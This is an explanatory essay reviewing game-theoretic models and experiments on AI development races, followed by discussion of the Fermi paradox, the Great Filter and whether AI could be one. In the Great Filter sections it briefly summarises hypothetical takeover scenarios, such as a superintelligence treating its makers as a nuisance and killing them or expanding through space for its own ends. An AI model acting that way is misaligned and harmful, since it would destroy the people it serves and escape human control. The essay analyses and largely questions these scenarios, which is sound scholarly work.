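The finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous is a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open. The finding depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this rule by letting luck affect who wins. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their formula, a state that is 0.2 ahead has a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 98% chance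 when it is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close together and abandon safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Openness would therefore help in an ordinary commercial race, where customers can switch to a better model next year, but it could do harm in a race for superintelligence if the first to build it gained a permanent advantage.

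Rivals can also observe each other's actions, which is different from knowing each other's capabilities. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing the technology and ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. They reach a level of risk at which neither would continue alone, so a firm that stops there can count on its rival to follow.

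If news that a firm has stopped travels very slowly, the firm gains little by stopping, because its rival keeps racing long after. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. Faster monitoring removes that equilibrium, but each firm still prefers to stop second. Both wait for confirmation and go somewhat too far, by an amount that depends on the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh added the possibility that the rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If each firm thinks this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in ruin, even when both firms are reasonable. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to ruin. With high trust, two reasonable firms almost always stop. In the middle range, somewhat faster detection can make things worse because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster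 still. The model probably exaggerates how much a firm loses by stopping first, since a real lab that stopped training could start again.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that inspections of research slow the race while the technology is under development but make the race less stable in the final "breakout", when one competitor may be about to win.

Labs disclose more by publishing their research than by only revealing their capabilities. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published its findings on capability, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some work private. Their findings also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

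### Can rivals slow down without a treaty?

In the next model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed whenever they like, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed between these extremes. There is no danger while both firms stay behind the safety research. Once either firm moves ahead of it, both face a risk of disaster, which may grow as the gap widens.

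The outcome depends largely on three numbers: α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress; β, the rate at which its rival's progress reduces that profit; and g, the speed of safety research. In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and the rate of disaster is constant once the technology is ahead of safety.

- Below a rate of (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.5, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace together. Each can do better by racing.
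- Between 0.5 and (1 − g)α, here 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing all the time is not.

In the low-risk case, both firms earn more when both race than when both keep to a safe pace, so racing is not a trap for them. The people who lose are those whose lives are not counted in the firms' profits. The middle case resembles the stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a determined rival earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once, a tiny difference but enough to keep the race going.

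A leader that wants to establish a safe pace has to let its rival catch up. Once they are level, both advance as fast as safety research allows, and the threat of an all-out race discourages either from breaking away. But if the leader is already too far ahead of safety research, it may prefer to keep its lead and accept the danger.

Secrecy makes racing harder to deter. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm could race for months before its rival noticed. In the model, a firm that races in secret for a time L builds a lead of L(1 − g) over a rival that keeps to the safe pace. If L is too long, the prospect of retaliation no longer deters the firm. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators track a company's unreleased models.

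Unlike real developers, the firms in this model know exactly how far safety research has progressed and when they are about to overtake it. Experiments described below suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

### Safer technology and riskier behaviour

Safety research does not always reduce the total danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that gradually learn how a dangerous technology works. In each period a state can wait and learn more, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives it a better chance of victory but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Making that version safer reduces the danger of each use but also tempts states to use it sooner.

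In one example from a 2022 draft, Stafford and colleagues supposed that one of two states was ahead and that enmity between them was fairly low. Both states always used the most powerful version if each use carried less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the weaker state could be content to wait, and above 20%, the leader could be too. An improvement that lowered the risk per use from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk of disaster. Beyond a certain point, further improvements did reduce the overall risk. The calculation assumes that the two states settle on the safest equilibrium available, which real rivals may fail to do.

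The same model complicates Roussel and colleagues' finding that the pressure to race is greatest when rivals are nearly level. Stafford and colleagues found that a state far behind gives up, while one that is only somewhat behind and very hostile to the leader may cut corners on safety to catch up, then become more cautious once it has drawn level. Helping a state that is somewhat behind could therefore make everyone safer in some cases, though it could make everyone less safe if the two states were less hostile.

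In Gan's model, labs also respond to better safety by racing faster, but this cancels only part of the benefit. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for capability from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe ends up at 66%.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two thresholds in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can keep to a safe pace at much lower risk. The two results are compatible because the models examine different changes. Stafford and colleagues model a reduction in the risk of using a powerful technology now, which makes it more attractive to use. Fudenberg and Koh model an increase in the rate at which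 waiting makes the technology safer, so a firm that waits gives up less. Safety research on AI probably does both, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### When regulation does harm

*To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, examines when a race needs regulation. It uses a model from evolutionary game theory, in which each team tends to copy whatever has worked well for others rather than calculate the best move, so successful behaviour spreads.

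*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race between two teams. The race takes a fixed number of steps, and in each round a team either pays for safety precautions or skips them. A team that skips them moves faster and gains a larger share of the market for products sold during the race. It also risks a disaster, and it may lose customers if its carelessness is discovered.

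The result depends on how soon a team can win. In a short race where the final prize is much larger than all other earnings and careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, two careless teams finish in two-thirds of the time, so they earn 1.5 times as much per month as two careful teams if nothing goes wrong. A one-in-three chance of losing everything exactly cancels this advantage. Below a risk of 33%, the teams are collectively better off if they all skip precautions. Above 78%, carelessness fails so often that teams copy the careful ones even without a rule requiring precautions. Between the two, the teams would be better off if all took precautions, but carelessness spreads because a careless team competing against a careful one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster.

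In this model, regulation is needed only in the middle range of risk. Forcing teams to take precautions when the risk is below 33% delays the benefits and does more harm than good. Han and colleagues found that in some long races the teams are too cautious, and society would gain by encouraging them to take risks.

These percentages do not apply to extinction, because a careless team in the model loses at most what it has earned. A sensible investor might accept a 30% chance of that loss, but hardly anyone would accept a 30% chance of human extinction to get the technology in two-thirds of the time. The model is a better guide to ordinary AI products, such as a medical program that its maker can withdraw. For such products, a rule meant to prevent catastrophe could well do more harm than good.

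### The most optimistic developer decides

A dangerous technology may appear even if nobody is competing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). Suppose several well-meaning groups could each release a technology, and each does so only if it believes the benefits outweigh the harm. All of them make errors of judgment. Since one release is enough, the decision falls to the most optimistic group.

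If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five actors each independently have a 20% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With ten actors it is 89%. If the five voted and went ahead only with a majority, the chance would be about 6%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend a "principle of conformity", under which an actor that alone wants to go ahead should give weight to the others' decision to hold back.

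The assumption of independent errors probably overstates the curse for AI developers. Their researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so they may well make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance would stay at 20% however many developers there were. Conformity also has a drawback, because a lone dissenter is sometimes right. Still, the curse would remain even if everyone became less greedy or less afraid of losing. The groups can escape it only by sharing their reasons or deciding together.

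### What people do when they play

Mathematical models assume that players consistently follow their own interests, and experiments can test whether people do. One of the best-known experiments used climate change as its example. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each of 180 students €40 and put them in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 a round into a common fund. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, that they would all lose the rest.

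An equal share of the target was €20. At a 90% risk, a student whose group reached the target by sharing equally kept €20 for certain, while a student whose group gave nothing could expect to keep only €4. But only five of the ten groups facing that risk reached the target. One in ten groups reached it at a 50% risk, and none did at a 10% risk, where giving nothing left a student with €36 on average.

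People cooperated more when the danger was greater, which supports the idea that warnings can help. But half the groups failed even when failure meant an almost certain loss, so a common interest in avoiding a loss is not always enough. AI developers also have a temptation the students did not, because they could win a prize by letting the others down. On the other hand, developers can talk, make public promises and hire people to study the consequences, which the students could not do. With €40 at stake, the experiment cannot show how often companies or governments would fail.

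In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people do not know how close they are to disaster. Groups of ten students could propose a target and make pledges before deciding how many chips to contribute. When everyone knew that 150 chips would prevent a catastrophe, most groups gave enough. When the number required could be anything from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe was almost certain. Uncertainty about how much the students would lose in a catastrophe had much less effect on cooperation.

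Suppose a chip costs €1 and a catastrophe costs each player €15. If the group is one chip short of a known threshold, the player who contributes it spends €1 to save €15. But if the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who pays for it. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

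This is probably the most troubling experimental result for AI. Developers disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, and they do not know which model would cause one. Each can tell itself that its next model is unlikely to do so, and each may be right. Governments could agree on a limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training, and they would know when a developer had exceeded it. But they still would not know whether a small excess was dangerous, and the developer could argue that it was harmless.

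In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play as companies racing in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced the company one step, or unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of ending it. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points. If it had played unsafe, the winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with its share of unsafe moves to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

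The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The more interesting results came from exploring the data afterwards, so another experiment is needed to confirm them. People were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who was level and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 80% higher if the rival had just played unsafe.

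The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who fell behind were somewhat more likely to take risks if both sides had just played safe, but this result was only narrowly statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out how each player had begun. The pattern seems to have reversed among players who had just taken a risk. The game also had no shared catastrophe, since careless players endangered only their own winnings. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so if the risk could kill them both.

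Role-playing games use fewer players and more detailed situations. In *Intelligence Rising*, policymakers, researchers and others play governments and AI companies over several imagined years. They decide what to build, negotiate with each other and deal with crises. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the imagined world, and good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last.

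How often the role-playing games ended badly is poor evidence about the real world. An expert playing a president knows more than a student about what a president could do, but does not face voters, generals or the end of a career. The game's designers were already worried about AI races, and they wrote the rules that determine how dangerous a race is. They did not run matched games with different rules to see which ones mattered. The games are more useful for finding complications that the mathematical models leave out. Cyber-espionage, for example, came up repeatedly. By stealing the leader's AI, a rival can erase in a day the lead that was supposed to give the leader time for precautions.

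## What is the Great Filter, and could AI be one?

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues "Where are they?", meaning beings from other planets. Our galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, and the observable universe has roughly 100 billion galaxies. Even if civilisations were rare, some should have sent out signals or ships long ago, yet nobody has found a trace of another civilisation. This apparent conflict is called the *Fermi paradox*.

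The distances between stars do not explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) considers spacecraft that land on a planet, mine it and build copies of themselves to send onwards. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth, within about twenty million. Intelligent life on Earth took billions of years to evolve, so a civilisation with a modest head start on us would have had plenty of time. Even if most civilisations preferred to stay at home, a single one that expanded would be enough to spread across the galaxy.

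### Nine steps

The economist Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed the steps by which dead matter could become a civilisation visible across space:

1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. animals with big brains that use tools
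8. a civilisation like ours
9. rapid expansion through space

Biologists have plausible accounts of how life developed into humans, and human history suggests that people will settle new places once they can. But if every step were as easy as these accounts suggest, we would see expanding civilisations. We see none, so at least one step must be very improbable. This barrier is called the Great Filter, and Hanson asked how much of it humanity still has to pass.

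Suppose there are 10^22 candidate planets, one for each star in the observable universe. If each has a probability P of producing a visible civilisation, the expected number of such civilisations is 10^22 × P. If that number were ten, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. We see none, so the expected number is probably not much more than one, which makes P at most about 10^−22.

To reach that last stage, a planet has to get through the steps behind us and then the steps ahead, so P is the product of two probabilities. The silence limits the product, and the easier one part is, the harder the other must be:

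| Chance that a planet reaches our stage | Number of planets that reach it | Highest plausible chance of going on to visible expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−20 | 100 | 10^−2 (1 in 100) |
| 10^−15 | 10 million | 10^−7 (1 in 10 million) |
| 10^−12 | 10 billion | 10^−10 (1 in 10 billion) |

In the last column, a civilisation that never leaves its own solar system counts as a failure, even if it lives happily for a billion years, so the column does not show the chance of survival. The filter ahead might be that travel between the stars is much harder than it looks, which would be no threat to anyone.

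Hanson thought that most of the filter lay in biology. He counted about nine hard steps in the evolution of life and added two other requirements, that there be a suitable planet and that humanity not destroy itself soon or permanently ban space settlement. If each of the eleven had a 1% chance of success, the chance of passing all of them would be 10^−22. The 1% chance this gives humanity comes from dividing the filter evenly, not from evidence about human affairs.

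The fossil record is only weak evidence of which steps were hard. Life seems to have appeared within about half a billion years of the Earth's cooling, but it could still be unlikely to start. Hanson explained why by imagining someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. Hardly anyone would open all five in time, but those who did would have spent an average of about 12, 14 and 14 minutes on the three hardest. The 100-hour lock would have taken them no longer than the 10-hour lock, because anyone slower would have run out of time.

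Earth is one of the rare planets where life has completed every step up to our stage. Only such planets have anyone to study the fossils, so a step that happened fairly quickly here may still almost never happen elsewhere.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom hopes that space probes will find Mars sterile. Suppose they found microbes instead, and biologists could show that these had arisen independently of life on Earth. If life began twice in one solar system, it must be fairly common.

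Suppose the discovery persuaded scientists that life begins a thousand times more easily than they had thought, and left their estimates of the other past steps unchanged. The chance of reaching our stage would rise from 10^−15 to 10^−12, which implies 10 billion civilisations like ours instead of 10 million. Because we still see none of them, the upper limit on the chance of getting through the remaining steps would fall from 10^−7 to 10^−10.

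Finding more complex life on Mars would be worse news. If we found only bacteria, the filter could still be a later step, such as the evolution of complex cells, which took some 1.8 billion years on Earth and apparently happened only once. The skeleton of a small mammal would rule out almost every biological step as the main obstacle, and Bostrom would conclude that most of the filter was probably still ahead of us.

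Finding microbes on Mars would matter much less if rocks had carried life between Mars and Earth, because life would then have begun only once. Scientists might also conclude that some later step in evolution was harder than they had thought, which would leave humanity's outlook roughly unchanged. Bostrom's argument works best for someone who had thought we see no sign of alien civilizations because life rarely begins.

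### Garrett's case for AI

Bostrom listed superintelligence with destructive goals among several possible future filters, along with nuclear war and engineered diseases. Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester who works on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), made a full argument for superintelligence as a filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024).

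He assumes that other technical civilisations arise in our galaxy and develop AI early, as we have. The danger begins before AI becomes superintelligent, because rival groups use it as a weapon and its rapid decisions could turn a conflict into nuclear war. A superintelligence might later regard its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

A species living on several planets could survive a disaster on one and learn from it. But Garrett expects AI to mature before a species can settle other planets. AI is largely a computing problem and can help improve itself, while space settlers face radiation, other hazards, and limits on energy and materials. Superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. If the same is true everywhere, civilisations face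 the danger from AI while they still live on only one planet. Garrett concludes that a technical civilisation typically lasts only 100 to 200 years.

He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy are detectable at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which suitable planets form by the chance that each produces a technical civilisation, and then by L, the number of years such a civilisation remains detectable. Garrett takes 0.1 suitable planets a year and an optimistic 10% chance for each, so the number of civilisations is

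N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L.

With L between 100 and 200 years, N is only 1 or 2. Present radio telescopes examine a small part of the sky at a time, so they would almost certainly miss one or two civilizations. Garrett therefore finds the short lifetime consistent with the failure of SETI searches to detect any.

The searches are consistent with Garrett's estimate that civilisations last 100 to 200 years, but they are also consistent with much longer lifetimes. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, his formula would give 100 of them, and a search of 1,000 stars out of 100 billion would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including even one. Garrett acknowledges that biologists often put the chance of a technical civilisation many orders of magnitude lower than he does. If it were one in a million instead of 10%, civilisations could last a million years and there would still usually be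 none to find. His estimate comes from his expectations about AI and space travel, with almost no support from the searches.

### Would we see the AI?

Garrett also points out that nobody has seen a civilisation that spans many stars or a whole galaxy. This absence is better evidence of a filter than a lack of radio signals, since such a civilisation would be much easier to notice than a faint signal. But it is also a problem for his theory, because an AI that killed its makers might go on to build such a civilisation itself.

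The essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* objects that an unfriendly AI (UFAI), whose goals conflict with those of its makers, would probably spread through space to collect resources for its own ends. The makers would be dead, but their planet would still have reached Hanson's ninth step. If many civilisations had ended this way, we would see the results, or would already have been wiped out ourselves. Garrett strengthens the objection by observing that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy.

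The objection does not show that AI is safe. Anyone who is confident that hostile AI is the main danger can conclude that the filter is mostly behind us and that hardly any civilisation has lived long enough to build such an AI. The forum post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* does argue that the silence is reassuring because, unless we are unique, something must stop AI from expanding without limit, or we would see it. But we may well be unique, at least in the part of the universe we can see. The post still expresses fear of the Great Filter and suggests that self-annihilation could be what stops everyone.

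Someone who thinks AI is the filter could reply that AI would destroy itself along with its makers. In Garrett's example of a nuclear war, the machines would stop working because nobody would be left to power and repair them. This is plausible for an AI that can start a war but cannot yet run an economy.

The AI might also survive and stay at home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports Sergey Popov's argument that a rational AI would see little point in colonising the galaxy if the motives were mainly prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that an AI could have better reasons, such as backing up itself and its knowledge in case of disaster. He calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a large nuclear reactor produces in about half a day. Many AIs might still stay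 at home, but that would explain the silence only if all of them did, and they need not share the same goals.

A third possibility is that the AI expands in ways that are hard to see. Ivliev expects small probes that lie dormant for long periods, use little power and leave living planets alone. Astronomers looking for the waste heat of whole galaxies would not notice them. But he thinks even one old civilisation of this kind would probably have left something in or near our solar system, since its probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Nobody has found such an object, but few people have looked carefully, and a small dead machine on the Moon or an asteroid would be easy to miss.

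Ivliev concludes that civilisations probably fail before they have a robotic industry in space that can maintain and extend itself. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from having one. On his account, AI could be the filter only if it brought civilisations down before it could maintain itself in space. Fairly limited AI could do this by causing a war or a collapse. A superintelligence that took control of a planet is a poor candidate, because it would probably go on to build the space industry itself.

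### A filter must stop nearly everyone

Suppose 10 million planets have each produced a civilisation like ours. If AI destroyed half of these civilisations, 5 million would remain. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) note in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that even a 99% rate of self-destruction would do little to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. In this example, it would leave 100,000, any one of which could fill its galaxy. To explain the silence, AI would have to stop all but about one in 10 million.

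Garrett's own figures, which are almost as demanding, imply that a new technical civilisation appears in our galaxy about once a century. At that rate, 50 million would have appeared in the last five billion years, and AI would have had to stop practically all of them from expanding.

This is why Bostrom considers asteroid strikes and giant volcanic eruptions poor candidates. Some civilisations would escape them by luck. A technology is a better candidate if every advanced civilisation eventually discovers it and it ruins nearly all of them. AI may well meet the first condition, since computers are useful to anyone who has them. The second is much harder to meet, because AI would have to ruin species with very different biology and politics. Some might be unusually cautious, have a single government, or settle other planets before inventing the computer. A common cause such as competition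 would have to lead nearly all of them to ruin despite these differences.

AI could still be a small part of the filter. Hanson considered the possibility, which he thought unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even this would account for only six of the filter's 22 powers of ten.

The silence therefore helps little in judging AI researchers' estimates, such as Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. If the chance of reaching our stage is 10^−22 or less, probably nobody else has faced the problem, and we should expect an empty sky whether AI would kill everyone or be harmless.

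### Perhaps there is no paradox

The Fermi paradox depends on the belief that there ought to be many civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this belief comes from treating guesses as measurements.

Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a simple example. Suppose a star produces a civilisation only if nine conditions are met, and the probability of each is between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If all nine are set to the middle value, 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^−44. But the true values might be lower, and a few low values multiplied together make a civilisation extremely unlikely. When they drew the nine values at random many times, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty, even though the average number of civilisations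 was still about 100.

Scientists know far less about the origin of life than this example assumes. Sandberg and colleagues think that estimates of how often life begins could reasonably differ by a factor of 10^200. They combined this with the uncertainty about the rest of the Drake equation and found an average of 27 million civilisations in a galaxy like ours, but a median of only 0.32. The optimistic cases raise the average far above the median, though more than half of all cases have less than one civilisation per galaxy. Before accounting for the fact that we have seen no sign of other civilisations, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

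They then took into account that we have detected no other civilisations. The result depends on what we assume astronomers would have noticed. If we assume only that 1,000 nearby stars have no detectable civilisation, the two probabilities rise to 53% and 39%. If we assume that no civilisation has ever settled our part of the galaxy, they rise to 99.6% and 85%.

The same calculation shows that the filter is likely to be at the origin of life. Taking the silence into account lowered the typical estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowered the typical estimate of how long a civilisation lasts by a factor of about two at most. The first estimate had more room to fall because it was very uncertain to begin with. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is mostly a reason to think life is rare, and very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

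This is probably the best answer to anyone who infers from the empty sky that AI will destroy us. Extremely rare life would itself be an enormous Great Filter, so the argument removes the need for another one ahead. The exact percentages depend on the judgments of Sandberg and colleagues, but the conclusion is not very sensitive to those judgments. Even when they gave every other term its most optimistic published value, the chance of being alone in the galaxy was 41%. The conclusion that the filter is behind us could fail if scientists narrowed their uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that arose independently on Mars would remove much of that uncertainty, so Bostrom would still have reason to dread such a discovery.

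Hanson later proposed another explanation, in which expanding civilisations exist but have not reached us yet. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), he and his colleagues distinguish "loud" aliens, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy, from "quiet" aliens, which lack at least one of these traits. They call the loud aliens in their simple model "grabby".

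The model starts from the different puzzle of why humans have appeared so early. The universe is about 14 billion years old, but many small stars will shine for trillions of years. If life has to pass several hard steps, most civilisations should arise much later than ours, on planets where life has had longer to pass them. Grabby aliens would explain our early arrival because, once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in an empty region. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore arise early.

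Civilisations that expand at close to the speed of light would also explain why we see nobody. Each would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion, so most observers would have little time to see it coming. Our seeing nobody would then be weak evidence about whether hostile AI expands, because AIs built by other species might be on their way. At least some civilisations, or their machines, would also have passed every step in the filter.

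The model allows for many civilisations that fail at our stage, but only if expansion is very rare. For our galaxy ever to have held even one other quiet civilisation, fewer than about one in 10,000 could go on to become grabby. However, the argument depends on humans being surprisingly early. We are not if there were fewer than two hard steps and planets stay habitable for only a short time, and nobody knows how long planets around small stars can support complex life.

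### Does our existence show that the filter is ahead?

A different argument for a filter ahead uses the fact that we exist. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, bases it on the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), the rule that you should consider a possible world more likely the more people it contains whom you could be.

Suppose two theories fit the silence equally well. In one, 100 civilisations reach our stage and about 1 in 100 goes on to expand. In the other, 10 billion reach our stage and about 1 in 10 billion expands. Both predict about one expanding civilisation. But the second has 100 million times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA makes it 100 million times as likely. Almost all the remaining probability therefore goes to the second theory, in which civilisations like ours nearly always fail.

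*Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's later summary of her thesis, argues that the main rival to SIA, the *self-sampling assumption*, leads to a similar warning. Under this assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. If the group includes people who will live after us, your position near the beginning would be less surprising if there were few of them. But as Grace acknowledges, the result depends on the choice of group, and a filter that comes after the group's last members makes little difference.

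The main objection to Grace's argument is that SIA may be a bad rule. It favours worlds with more people so strongly that a philosopher could claim to know, without any astronomical observations, that the universe is enormous, because an enormous universe would contain more people. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, examined several arguments for SIA and found them flawed or inconclusive. SIA's defenders reply that the alternatives are worse. According to *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. The doomsday argument predicts from our place in the order of human births that there will not be many more people.

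Other critics accept SIA but dispute what follows from it. *SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument ignores the galaxy's age, which we know roughly, and that what the silence means depends on how long other civilisations have had to expand. SIA may also favour the theory that we are in a simulation run by a civilisation that has already passed the filter, because a civilisation that spread across space could simulate far more people in our apparent situation than exist in all the unexpanded civilisations put together.

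Even if the argument succeeds, it does not point to AI in particular. A comment on *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* concludes that, under the self-indication assumption (SIA), people should worry less about AI relative to other existential risks than they otherwise would. An AI that took over the galaxy would not leave the sky empty, so a filter ahead of us would more probably be something that stopped both people and machines from expanding.

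## How is the Great Filter applied to the AI race?

The empty sky is weak evidence about AI, but people who write about the AI race also use the Great Filter as an analogy for a social trap. The analogy runs as follows:

1. On any world, a species reaches advanced technology through competition, first between organisms and later between groups such as companies or states.
2. Competition rewards whoever builds a powerful technology first, and penalises whoever spends time and money on making it safe.
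3. Sooner or later, one of these technologies can ruin the whole species, and no competitor gains by giving it up alone.
4. The same failure to stop could therefore recur on every world.

This could be true even if humanity is the only technological species that has ever existed, because the claim is about what would happen to any species in our position. *Is AI the Great Filter*, a blog post by mathewsachin (2026), briefly argues that a first mover with fewer safety constraints can dominate, so everyone may make a habit of "deploy first, patch later", which is the wrong approach to a technology that could end civilisation.

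### Amodei's thousands of worlds

The best-known version is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, the head of a frontier developer. The essay begins with a scene from the film *Contact* in which a panel asks an astronomer what one question she would ask an alien civilisation. She says she would ask how it got through its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei thinks humanity is entering the same stage, because AI is about to give it enormous power and its institutions may not be mature enough to handle that power.

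Near the end he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that a company that held back would hardly delay the technology, because its competitors would soon build it anyway. Even if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and he sees no means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop. The money at stake also makes modest rules hard to pass. He calls this "the trap": AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation can hardly restrain it at all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) considered this his bleakest passage, and Quartz took his thesis to be that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down.

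Amodei then imagines that "this same story plays out on thousands of worlds". A species learns to use tools, industrialises, perhaps survives nuclear weapons, and faces its hardest test when it makes machines that think. The passage is very close to the filter analogy but does not use the term. However, Amodei expects the result to depend on a species' character and determination, and a test that most species could pass by making an effort would not be a Great Filter. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

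Amodei's reasons for thinking that nobody can stop are also facts about Earth in 2026, where several companies are closely matched, rival states distrust each other and nobody can enforce a halt. Any of these could change. Amodei proposed denying advanced chips to authoritarian states for a few years, so that democracies could spend some of their lead on safety while common rules restrained their own companies. Six months later he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a call for tools to slow the whole field. Signing it was compatible with his pessimism, which rested partly on the lack of enforcement. But if new tools could make a slowdown possible on Earth, then it is not inevitable that every species fails to overcome this obstacle.

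### Competition before there were people

*The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Ronn's summary of part of his book *The Darwinian Trap*, links the filter to competition most explicitly. Ronn suggests that instead of a single Great Filter, natural selection filters life continuously, because it can favour individuals that gain by harming the group they depend on.

One of Ronn's examples is RNA, which carried genetic information early in the history of life. Short strands copy themselves faster than long ones, so they tend to crowd out the long strands that hold useful information. Ronn thinks life probably got past this problem when membranes enclosed the longer strands and protected them. Cells in a body face a similar problem with cancer, which the immune system helps to suppress. He lists eight such stages, each with a destructive form of competition and the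 kind of cooperation that overcame it. The eighth stage is the present global arms race between countries and companies, and Ronn puts a question mark in place of its solution.

Ronn warns against taking reassurance from the seven successes because of survivorship bias, which means judging the odds only from those who survived. He imagines 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own living things. If a self-destructive gene empties one-sixth of the remaining rooms in every generation, about one room still holds life after 126 generations. Its inhabitants would have an unbroken record of survival, yet they would still have a one-in-six chance of dying out in the next generation. Humanity's record is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. The example is not evidence of danger either, because Ronn chose the one-in-six figure for illustration.

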